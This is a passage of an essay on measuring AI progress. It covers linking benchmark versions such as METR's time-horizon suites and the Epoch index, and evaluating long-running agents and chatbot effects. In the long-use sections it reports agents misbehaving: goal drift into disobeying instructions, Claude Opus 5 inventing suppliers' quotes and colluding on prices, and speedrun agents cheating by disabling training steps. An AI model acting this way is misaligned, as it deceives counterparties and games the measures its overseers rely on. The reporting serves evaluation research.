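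The formula also assumes that scores follow the same S-shaped curve on every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, improving from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95% counts as one unit of capability each time. If the right curve were a straight line, the same three improvements would be 23, 15 and 7 points, and progress would appear to be slowing.

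These curves fit the data almost equally well. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), a critique of AI measurement, cites a comparison by the index's designers in which a straight line cut off at the top and bottom explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, and the S-curve explained 86.4%. The choice of curve matters little for the overall pattern, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with models' rank order on it, but it matters more for judging whether one step between releases was bigger than another.

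Limited overlap also weakens the index. Most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks, and the index treats each benchmark as one question. A good test of human ability may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers. Even with that much data, linking tests for different school ages is notoriously difficult. Lewis notes that children's progress can seem to speed up or slow down as they go through school, depending on the method.

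The index also has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, because only the difference between them enters the formula. Multiplying them all by 50 and dividing the slopes by 50 doesn't change the predictions either. GPT-5's score rose from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale. It would be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 50% more capable than a model with a score of 100.

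Ho and colleagues hope to use the index as an early warning that AI systems are speeding up AI research. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. This suggests that noise may not prevent early detection, but a simulation can't show whether real benchmarks keep the same relation to capability over time.

### When every question is new

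ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has an extreme version of the linking problem. Models have to predict future events, so the benchmark can't reuse a question once the answer is known. One month's questions may also be much easier than another's.

The benchmark scores forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. To compare forecasters who answered different questions, its difficulty adjustment splits each score into two parts:

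Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + error

Suppose model A averages 0.10 on the March questions and model B averages 0.14 on the September ones, where lower scores are better. A group of forecasters who answered both sets averaged 0.12 in March and 0.18 in September, so the September questions were harder by 0.06. B beat the group by 0.04 and A beat it by only 0.02, so B did better after adjusting for difficulty, even though A had the better raw score.

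This works if a hard question adds about the same amount to everyone's score. It could fail if a new batch suits AI models better than people. The shared forecasters' skill also has to stay constant, which is a problem when they are models with fixed training data. A model whose data end in January will be more out of date in September than in March, unless it can search for news. Its scores will get worse, the September questions will look harder than they are, and newer models will get too much credit for answering them.

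### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR calls its original suite of 170 tasks TH1 and the enlarged suite of January 2026 TH1.1. To create TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the definition, human time or both for 53. It made most of the removals and revisions because the tasks were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. That left 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the 228 in the new suite.

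METR records the time a human needs for every task, which gives it a way to link results across test suites that ordinary benchmarks lack. If human time fully captured difficulty, a model would have the same horizon on the old and new suites, apart from noise. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but the changes had a pattern. Two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while five newer models rose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose by 7%, Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, Claude Opus 4 by 18%, o3 by 29% and GPT-5 by 55%.

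METR left out models that were no longer available and some that had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. It also left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

The shared models allow only a rough conversion for the models METR didn't rerun, because no single conversion factor works for the whole series. xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes on TH1. The horizons of the five recent models above rose by about 23% on average (geometric mean), which would put Grok 4 at about 134 minutes on TH1.1. If it had changed as little as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would be at 117 minutes, and if it had changed as much as GPT-5, it would be at 169. Using the GPT-4 results would lower its horizon instead.

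METR also changed the software that runs its tests, moving from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. It checked how the move affected results by running what was effectively a bridge study. The results for o3 show the effect of changing the software separately from the effect of changing the tasks.

| o3's 50% horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
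| TH1 tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| TH1.1 tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

On the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did somewhat better in Vivaria, but on the new tasks the choice of software made almost no difference to them or to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the rise in o3's horizon therefore came from the change in tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

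Since the estimated horizons of old models mostly fell and those of new ones rose, the trend got steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to keep the TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to calculate it, so the old and new estimates use the same values for those three models.

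The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported, after TH1.1 came out, that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 110 days, almost exactly the rate TH1 already implied for models since 2024. TH1.1's doubling time of 89 days implies about 17-fold growth a year. The difference between tenfold and 17-fold comes from measuring mostly the same models with a different set of tasks, so it isn't a sign that AI progress sped up in January.

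### What mixing versions costs

Anyone who takes one model's horizon from an old article and another's from METR's current chart can easily mix versions. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 minutes on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5, released 109 days later, had horizons of 289 and 320 minutes. The doubling time between two models is the number of days between them divided by log₂ of the ratio of their horizons. Using only the TH1 horizons, it is 109 / log₂(289/138), or 102 days.

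The table gives all four combinations. The last column repeats the calculation for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which came out 986 days before Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on TH1 and 3.5 minutes on TH1.1.

| Earlier model's horizon | Opus 4.5's horizon | Doubling time from GPT-5 | Doubling time from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | TH1 | 102 days | 172 days |
| TH1.1 | TH1.1 | 188 days | 151 days |
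| TH1 | TH1.1 | 90 days | 167 days |
| TH1.1 | TH1 | 251 days | 155 days |

The choice of versions changes the answer by a factor of 2.8 over 109 days but by only about 14% over 986 days. A shift between versions adds or removes a fixed fraction of a doubling, which matters much more when the models are one doubling apart than when they are six apart.

These two models illustrate how mixing TH1 and TH1.1 results can mislead, but two points aren't enough to estimate a trend. TH1.1 shows slower progress between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 than TH1 does, even though it shows a faster trend across all models since 2023. The estimates are also noisy. On TH1.1, the 95% confidence interval is 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5.

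### A change without a new version number

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which changed the horizons even though the tasks and the models' answers stayed the same. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours in February to about 12 hours after the correction. For Opus 4.5, METR gave 320 minutes in January, while Lewis quotes 293 minutes in August.

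The old and corrected figures are both TH1.1 results, so a version name isn't enough to identify a number. For Opus 4.5, the figure of 289 minutes comes from TH1, while 293 comes from a different set of tasks and a corrected curve. Someone who finds 289, 293 and 320 minutes in three articles might guess that the first two are the same measurement with a small rounding difference.

This is also the easiest kind of change to correct for. METR already had a record of every pass and failure, so it could refit the old results without rerunning any models. It couldn't do that if the tasks changed.

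### TH2

METR released the next version, TH2, in November 2026, with tasks that take people far longer. The doubling time reported across TH1.1 and TH2 is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is about 12 days shorter than the four months Newsroom America gives for the original chart. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 had already shortened the doubling time by 20 to 34 days, depending on the starting year, so a 12-day difference is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

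The longer the series, the less a trend across two versions depends on the join. Suppose TH2 gave the same models horizons 50% longer than TH1.1 did, a shift no larger than GPT-5's in the previous update. That would add about 0.58 of a doubling at the join. If the apparent doubling time were 3.6 months, removing the shift would lengthen it to 3.9 months in a two-year series and to 5.5 months in a six-month series. A shift of this size would therefore have fairly little effect on the long-run trend, but it could greatly change an estimate based on the last few months.

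The join between old and new tasks could also hide growth. Lewis warned in August, before TH2 came out, that extending METR's scale upwards would be "fiendish" if different people set the times for the new tasks. If the testers on the longest tasks worked twice as fast as the earlier ones, horizons measured on those tasks would be half as long as they should be, and the trend would seem to slow just as models reached them. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this bias.

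Instead of using the new tasks, some forecasters convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such conversions rely on a rule of thumb derived from models that METR has measured, and before TH2 METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The chart therefore applies the rule well beyond the range in which anyone had checked it.

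### Do the steps have equal size?

Linking puts two tests on one scale, but it doesn't make the steps on that scale equal. Steps are equal on an interval scale, such as a thermometer's, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. If he is right, the measures can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so they can't show whether capability itself is accelerating.

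Lewis's main example is the contrast between Epoch's chart, where progress is close to a straight line, and METR's, where horizons rise ever more steeply. He thinks the two charts show essentially the same thing. METR's success curve has nearly the same formula as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability. On METR's suite, each extra 6 percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in tasks solved appear as exponential growth in hours.

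Treating capability as proportional to time horizon has odd consequences. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, has a horizon of 719. By that measure, the 426-minute increase would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits this comparison may be unfair, given how noisy the latest horizons are, but any exponential curve eventually produces comparisons like it.

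He suspects that the exponential has more to do with people than with AI. As a problem gets harder for someone, the time she needs grows exponentially, and a less able person needs some constant multiple of that time. A maths student may solve in an hour what would take a school leaver months, but few people would call the student a thousand times better at maths.

Lewis also thinks linking may have created the apparent acceleration of 2024. METR's suite joins very short tasks to much longer software jobs, and the longer jobs may separate models more sharply because small gains on each step compound over a long job. A constant rate of improvement would then look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and their scores began to depend on the long ones. METR's trend does bend once models have solved about 25% of the tasks, which is roughly where the short ones end.

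The trend in Epoch's index could have steepened for a similar reason. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, programming and reasoning, areas that suited the new reasoning models. Lewis calculates that the slopes of these benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones. WeirdML V2, where Epoch AI found no acceleration, has a relatively shallow slope.

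This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, as Lewis acknowledges. Steeper benchmarks would also appear if capability really had accelerated and the formula had handled them correctly. He didn't refit the index using only older or only newer benchmarks because he expected the remaining data to be too sparse to show a change in trend either way. He does establish that two measures with a join in the same place don't independently confirm each other.

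The same objection applies to METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, according to the Indian Express). The claim that Anthropic made two years of progress in one holds only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress before and after that date. The confidence interval for the growth rate doesn't account for the possibility that this amount changed.

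The best reply is that useful scales don't have to start with equal steps. In a comment on Lewis's post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader points out that even for temperature, different ways of measuring give scales that agree only where someone has made them agree. Scientists and engineers deal with this by building models that predict the outcomes they need and checking those predictions repeatedly. On this view, an evaluator should ask which scale best predicts finished projects or research output, and needn't settle which one measures capability itself.

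Lewis partly agrees, since he hopes AI measurement will one day follow the history of the thermometer. But he notes that early thermometers with different liquids roughly agreed, whereas AI measures differ in the basic shape of their trends. Another commenter says basically everyone who works on these metrics already accepts his argument.

The reply seems right for many practical questions. A manager who wants to know when agents will complete jobs that take people a week can use hours, whether or not each hour is an equal step in capability. She still needs a reliable link between those hours and her own jobs.

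Some claims about speed also stay true under any rescaling that keeps models in the same order. Suppose an open model matches the best closed model's score after nine months, and the next open model matches the next closed one after six. The lag has shrunk by three months, however large the gaps in capability were. A claim that capability grew twice as fast this year could become false under such a rescaling, because it depends on the size of those gaps.

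### What a report should publish

Later researchers can link a result only if the evaluator has kept enough detail. METR does better than most here. Its tracker keeps TH1 and TH1.1 as separate series and links to the analysis code and raw data. A single horizon or index score in a press release is almost useless for this purpose. A full record would include:

- The pass or failure of every run on every task. Without these results, METR could not have corrected its curves in March without rerunning the models.
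- The version of the tasks, the harness, the scoring rules and the statistical analysis, with the date of each. "TH1.1" covers two sets of estimates.
- A list of the tasks that were added, removed or revised. Even if the tasks themselves are secret, permanent identifiers let others find the ones that stayed the same.
- Human times for each attempt, including failures, and an anonymous code for each tester. With those codes, ErnestScribbler could check whether stronger testers did the harder tasks.
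- For an index, the benchmark scores that went into it, the fitted difficulties and slopes, and the convention that fixes its zero and unit.

Results for the same models on both the old and new versions of a test are the most valuable data for linking the two, and the most expensive to collect. These models should cover a wide range of ability because a new version can affect weak and strong models differently, as when the move to TH1.1 lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's. For at least a few models, evaluators should also change the tasks and the testing software separately, as METR did with o3.

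NAEP ended up with two assessments, one that can change with the curriculum and another that keeps its old questions and procedures to measure long-term trends. AI evaluators can't copy this for long, because models would saturate the fixed test. They can instead run each new frontier model on both the old and new suites for a generation or two, while the old suite still has tasks the models fail. Developers could help by keeping retired models available to evaluators, so that more than 14 models can be run on both suites the next time the suite changes.

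## Behaviour and effects that appear only over long use

In a 2026 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini handled 12 coding requests on a payment service, with instructions to keep the software fast by skipping a repeated security check. An AI judge found no deliberate violations at the first request in any of the ten runs, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported full compliance. By the ninth request, the model was breaking the rule in every run.

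In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) planted comments in the code that argued for more security. They shuffled the order of the requests between runs, so harder requests at the end can't explain the rise. But the model had read more of these comments by the ninth request, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer run from that of more persuasion. The result also depended heavily on the model. In the same setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke the rule, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run, though it did so every time in that run.

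GPT-5 mini drifted towards caution, which many security engineers would welcome. It mostly kept following its instructions when they favoured security and the comments gave arguments for speed. Still, anyone who can edit the code could exploit a model's preference for security to make it disobey legitimate instructions. Saebo and colleagues conclude that companies can't rely on initial compliance checks.

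### Why agents drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, developed an earlier test of goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio, with instructions to either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. News articles and emails pushed them towards the other goal without ordering them to change.

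The drift score for an agent's purchases is the share of its budget that it puts into the right stocks in a run without pressure, minus the share in the test run, which applies pressure. An agent that puts 80% into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. An agent that does better under pressure scores zero.

In the harder version, an agent whose real goal was low emissions first had to pursue profit for up to 64 simulated quarters and then switch back. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but to very different degrees. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and its only lapse was a slight failure to sell those it already held.

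Arike and colleagues then investigated why longer phases caused more drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with nonsense, drift grew with the amount of nonsense. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, much as past errors affected the models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. But if the explanation is right, an evaluator can't simulate a long deployment by padding a short one with filler text.

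Another cause, according to Chen and colleagues, is that a harness summarising older messages can silently erase information, including a rule the agent is meant to follow. An evaluation that ends before the first summary can't reveal this.

By 2026 the original test had become too easy. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that the newer models they tested showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the setting.

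If a company upgrades the model behind an agent in the middle of a long job, the new model may continue the old model's mistakes, even if it passes every test from a clean start.

Menon and colleagues also tried a quick proxy for resistance to drift: they gave each model contradictory goals, one in the developer's instructions and one from the user, and checked which it followed. Qwen3-235B did well on this test but inherited drift easily, while the Gemini models did badly but often resisted drift better. These results don't support using the quick test instead of the long one, though with so few models they can't rule out a modest relationship between the two.

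The scores from the two share-trading studies aren't comparable. Arike and colleagues added up investments over the whole test period, whereas Menon and colleagues measured the portfolio at each step. An agent that drifts early and then fully recovers keeps a positive score on the first measure but returns to zero on the second. The later study also used clearer instructions and dropped one kind of distraction.

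### A simulated year in business

Menon's runs lasted a few dozen steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, and each run took 5 to 10 hours and about 25 million tokens. The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to order stock by email, set prices and refill the machine, none of which is hard on its own.

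Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. OpenAI's o3-mini did well early on, then went through long periods of waiting for the next day while the daily fee reduced its balance. A test that ended after a simulated month would have missed much of that decline.

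In Sonnet's shortest run, the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to restock, decided to close the business and tried to contact the FBI, all within about 18 simulated days. Repeating a short test many times could have caught this failure, but o3-mini's slow decline would show only in a long test.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between failures and the point at which an agent's context window filled up. An evaluator therefore couldn't have saved time by testing just past that point. They also report that all the models used their tools much less after about 120 days. Part of that fall is because runs ended on different days, so fewer of them contributed to the later averages.

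The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds.

| Model | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |

Agents no longer reliably collapse, but they may still be far from doing the job well. Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times Astra's result. This figure is an estimate of what is possible, not a measured human score.

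Five runs per model also leave the ranking uncertain. The two Claude models differ by $245, far less than either one's margin. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is clear if the margins are standard deviations of the five runs, but it is only 1.8 times its standard error if they are standard errors.

Plotting $2,218 and $15,515 on one chart would be a mistake. The second version of the benchmark adds new difficulties and counts only money, whereas the first also counted unsold stock as part of an agent's wealth. Counting only money would have made a big difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, because just one of its five original runs ended with more than $500 in cash.

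The balance also leaves out how an agent made its money. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Andon Labs found that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. In runs where models competed, it made or joined agreements to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It had noted at one point that price-fixing could be illegal. A single-question test might show whether a model recognises price-fixing, but a test has to run long enough for the model to make a truce before it can show whether the model breaks it.

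To find such behaviour, someone has to read the logs. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe software from the UK's AI Security Institute that divides a long run into labelled phases and links each label to the original record. They tried it on one run from the research evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the agents generated 13 million tokens. The labels showed a lot of operational work and paper-writing, but little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. AI judges assign many of the labels, so a reviewer still has to check them. The software also can't make up for having too few runs. If an agent goes badly wrong in one run out of five on average, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all look fine.

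### Failures too rare to see in a test

Some failures take a long time to appear only because they are rare. If a model fails in each use with probability p, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 uses. A test of 1,000 uses has about a 1% chance of catching it. In a million uses, at least one failure is almost certain (99.995%), and the expected number is about ten.

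A test with no failures is weak evidence of reliability in large-scale use. If a system has no failures in 1,000 uses, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a million uses. Confirming a rate below one in 100,000 at the same confidence level would take about 300,000 uses without a failure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. Prompts differ greatly in how likely they are to cause a failure, and researchers can often measure that likelihood without observing the failure. For example, they can calculate the probability that a model assigns to a particular harmful answer, even if it is one in a million.

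The method concentrates on the riskiest prompts. Let p now be the probability of failure for one prompt. The researchers transform it:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the riskiest prompts, ψ rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts sampled. The method fits a line to the highest values in the test and extends it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

In this invented example, an evaluator has tested 1,000 prompts. The first two rows come from the test, and the rest are extrapolated.

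| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The model would probably never have failed during the test, but the evaluator should expect a million prompts to include one that causes failure about 6.5% of the time. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had used to make them, and most were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. A developer could use such forecasts to spot a problem, but not to tell whether to expect five failures or fifty.

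The forecast assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts, but people trying to misuse a model will search for the worst prompts. It also doesn't show how a model behaves later in a long run. An evaluator could sample a million first requests to GPT-5 mini without learning how it behaves at the ninth. She would have to sample whole runs, and a thousand runs as long as those in the original Vending-Bench would use about 25 billion tokens.

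### Four weeks with a chatbot

A simulation can cover years in hours, but effects on people have to be measured in real time. In one of the larger experiments on chatbot use, Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to conversations about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything at all. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

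People who used the chatbot by voice initially seemed less lonely and less dependent on it than those who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. In all the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to feel lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less.

The researchers randomly assigned the format and topics, so those choices probably caused the differences between the groups. But participants decided how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Since everyone used a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

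It is also hard to predict a chatbot's effects after a year from its effects after a month. Suppose a chatbot reduces the time people spend with friends by 1% after four weeks. If the effect keeps growing at the same pace, the reduction will be about 13% after a year. If it levels off, it will stay at 1%, and if it came from the novelty of the chatbot, it may vanish. Weekly measurements help a little because they show whether the change is already slowing. But early effects can still be misleading, as in the California job-training programme, where the effect faded.

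A month is long enough to compare the early effects of different versions of a product and to catch large harms that appear quickly. To estimate effects over a year from those results, researchers need data on people followed for a year, as with the surrogate index. Data from users of an older chatbot may not apply to users of a new one.

### Doctors without their AI

Loss of skill is easy to overlook because people's results can improve while they have the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by studying colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four clinics in Poland. It compared 795 from the three months before the clinics introduced AI to help spot polyps with 648 from the three months after.

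Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations before and 22.4% of those after. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, so a change in the patients or the workload between the two periods could explain some of the fall. It also covers only a few months, so the doctors' skill could have recovered or declined further since. Still, the outcome is close to what patients care about, and a decline of this size within months is a good reason to run a randomised trial. Such a trial could give some clinics the AI a year before others and regularly test all the doctors without it.

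### When the model changes before the study ends

A year-long trial of an AI product will probably outlast the model it began with. Researchers therefore need to decide whether to measure the effect of one model or the effect of an AI service that keeps changing. Most users experience the changing service, but a developer that wants to know which training choice caused a problem needs results for a single model.

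To measure the effect of one model, the developer can keep a frozen version available to participants. This gives the cleanest result, but most people may no longer use that version when the study ends. Participants may also switch to something better before then.

When a service changes during a study, researchers can stagger when participants start using it. In a hypothetical trial, people are randomly assigned to start in January, April or July, and everyone moves to a new model on 1 July. The researchers score dependence on the chatbot as the increase over people who don't use it.

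| Start | End of March | End of June | End of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| April | not started | 2 | 6 |
| July | not started | not started | 4 |

The new model seems to have added 2 points to everyone's dependence score. In September, when everyone has the same model, each extra three months of use adds 2 points. After three months of use, people who had only the new model score 4, compared with 2 for those who had only the old one. With only the January group, researchers would see scores of 2, 4 and 8 and might conclude instead that dependence accelerates with use.

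That reading holds only if the new model affects newcomers and long-term users equally. Something else in the summer could also have raised the scores. The researchers can check this by keeping some people on the old model after July.

Studies with staggered groups still take a year. If a model will be in use for only a few months, researchers can repeat the same early measurements with each new release, for example by running an identical four-week trial. If the first-month results change sharply, last year's long-term findings probably don't apply to the new model. If the results stay the same, the old findings are more plausible, though the new model could still have different effects later. Every few releases, researchers could follow at least one group for much longer to check whether the early measurements still predict the later ones.

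Frozen versions are easier to use for agents than for people, but an evaluator has to freeze the simulated world too. In the original Vending-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies and helped set customer demand. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a rival business simulation, points out that replies written by a language model make runs vary. Vending-Bench 2 still uses such replies. If a newer model played the suppliers, it might bargain harder, which would make an unchanged agent look worse at business than before.

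## When the target measure does not yet exist

Researchers validate a proxy by comparing it with the target in at least a few cases. Netflix waited 63 days to see how well two weeks of data had predicted the result, and METR asked maintainers to review patches that had passed their tests. But for some long-horizon properties, nobody has measured the target for any AI system. Which evidence can substitute for the measurement depends on why it is missing.

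| Why the measure is missing | Example | Evidence that still bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Too costly to build | Success on projects that take people months | Long projects with a running score, comparisons of cost, estimates of difficulty |
| Not yet defined | How much AI speeds up research | Several measures of progress, each with a stated definition |
| Not yet resolved | A forecast for 2040 | Accuracy on short questions, old long-range forecasts, agreement among forecasters |
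| Impossible to run safely | Whether a system would abuse great power | Simulated opportunities, tests of capability, tests of safeguards |

A developer with enough money could hire people to do fifty month-long projects and then give the same projects to its AI agents. Money wouldn't help a researcher who hasn't decided what "twice as fast" means. Anyone can check forecasts for 2040 by waiting, but the answers will come too late for most of the decisions that depend on them. Giving an AI system control of a power grid to see whether it misuses that control would be unacceptable regardless of the budget or time available.

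### Projects that take people months

For now, evaluators extrapolate to month-long projects. Kwa, writing for METR, says that METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubled every six to seven months, put a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and doubling every four months gives about May 2027.

Kwa warns against reading much into either kind of date, because a horizon of months or years is ill-defined. METR's tasks were all self-contained when he wrote, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work together. He asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. He sees no right answer, because none of the tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person.

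Suppose an agent is asked to replace a hospital's records system, a three-year job. It finishes 60% of such projects with weekly feedback from a manager and 5% without. Its 50% horizon is therefore longer than three years if feedback is allowed and much shorter if it isn't. More testing can't settle whether to allow feedback, so the evaluator has to choose a rule and state it. Lee points out that goals in real workplaces also change during a project, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

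The shape of the trend is another problem. An AI that could do everything people can do would arguably have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has a setting for this in its model, and Kwa notes that changing that setting alone can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050.

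Estimates of how long month-long work takes humans could be very rough. The estimates Barry checked were usually within a factor of four. If estimates for month-long work were equally accurate, a task estimated at 160 hours could take anywhere from one week to four months, and one estimate in five would be further off. Random errors would partly cancel out across many tasks, but if every estimate were off by a factor of four in the same direction, the date for a month-long horizon would move by eight months at the current pace.

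Besides human time, evaluators could also record other features of each task, such as how vague the instructions are, what a solution is worth, how much help the agent needs, and the combined cost of the people and AI who complete it. Suppose agents pass 70% of clearly specified two-hour tasks and 30% of vague ones. They would score 66% on a suite in which 90% of the tasks are clear, but would pass 50% of the tasks at a company where half the work is vague. An evaluator who had recorded vagueness could correct for this difference.

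Combined cost looks especially useful for long projects. Few programmers will spend a month working without AI, so it is becoming hard to time people working unaided. Measuring cost lets people use agents as they normally would, and it covers a whole team without anyone having to decide whose hours count. But AI labour keeps getting cheaper, so an unchanged task would seem to get easier every year. Evaluators would have to keep dated sets of tasks and prices, much as statisticians do for inflation. A list of eight features is also harder to interpret than a number of hours, and a forecast fitted to all eight would probably be less robust.

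### Comparing what people and agents achieve for the same money

METR's expenditure horizon is a measure of this kind. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the better choice, and above it, the person is.

METR tried measuring an expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers had cut the training time of a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR estimated that each 1% of speed-up takes 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. If an agent gains 1% with its first $500 and nothing after that, its expenditure horizon is $2,500, the amount a person needs to match it.

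The agents started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder, their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that around 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were small adjustments to settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

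METR estimates the total human effort at about $250,000, or about 76 times the best agent's horizon. At $150 an hour, that is about ten months of one person's work, so the method can measure a very long project without anyone timing it from start to finish. It also doesn't require a definition of "finished", since every gain in speed counts.

However, the estimate of human cost is weak. If people need $5,000 for each 1% instead of $2,500, the horizon of the agent in the example doubles without the agent improving. METR's figures also suggest that the cost of each 1% isn't constant. The volunteers' 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 compounded improvements of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at $2,500 each. Early improvements were probably much cheaper than late ones, in which case an agent's horizon depends on where in the project it starts.

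METR also tested agents working alone, whereas most researchers use them as tools. It expects a sensible combination of people and AI to do better than either alone, but hasn't measured that. Newer models have come out since the study.

### Work that only experts can score

Progress on the speedrun can be timed, but much research has no comparable measure. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included work that needs judgment, such as designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, to see how far progress on easily checked tasks carries over to it.

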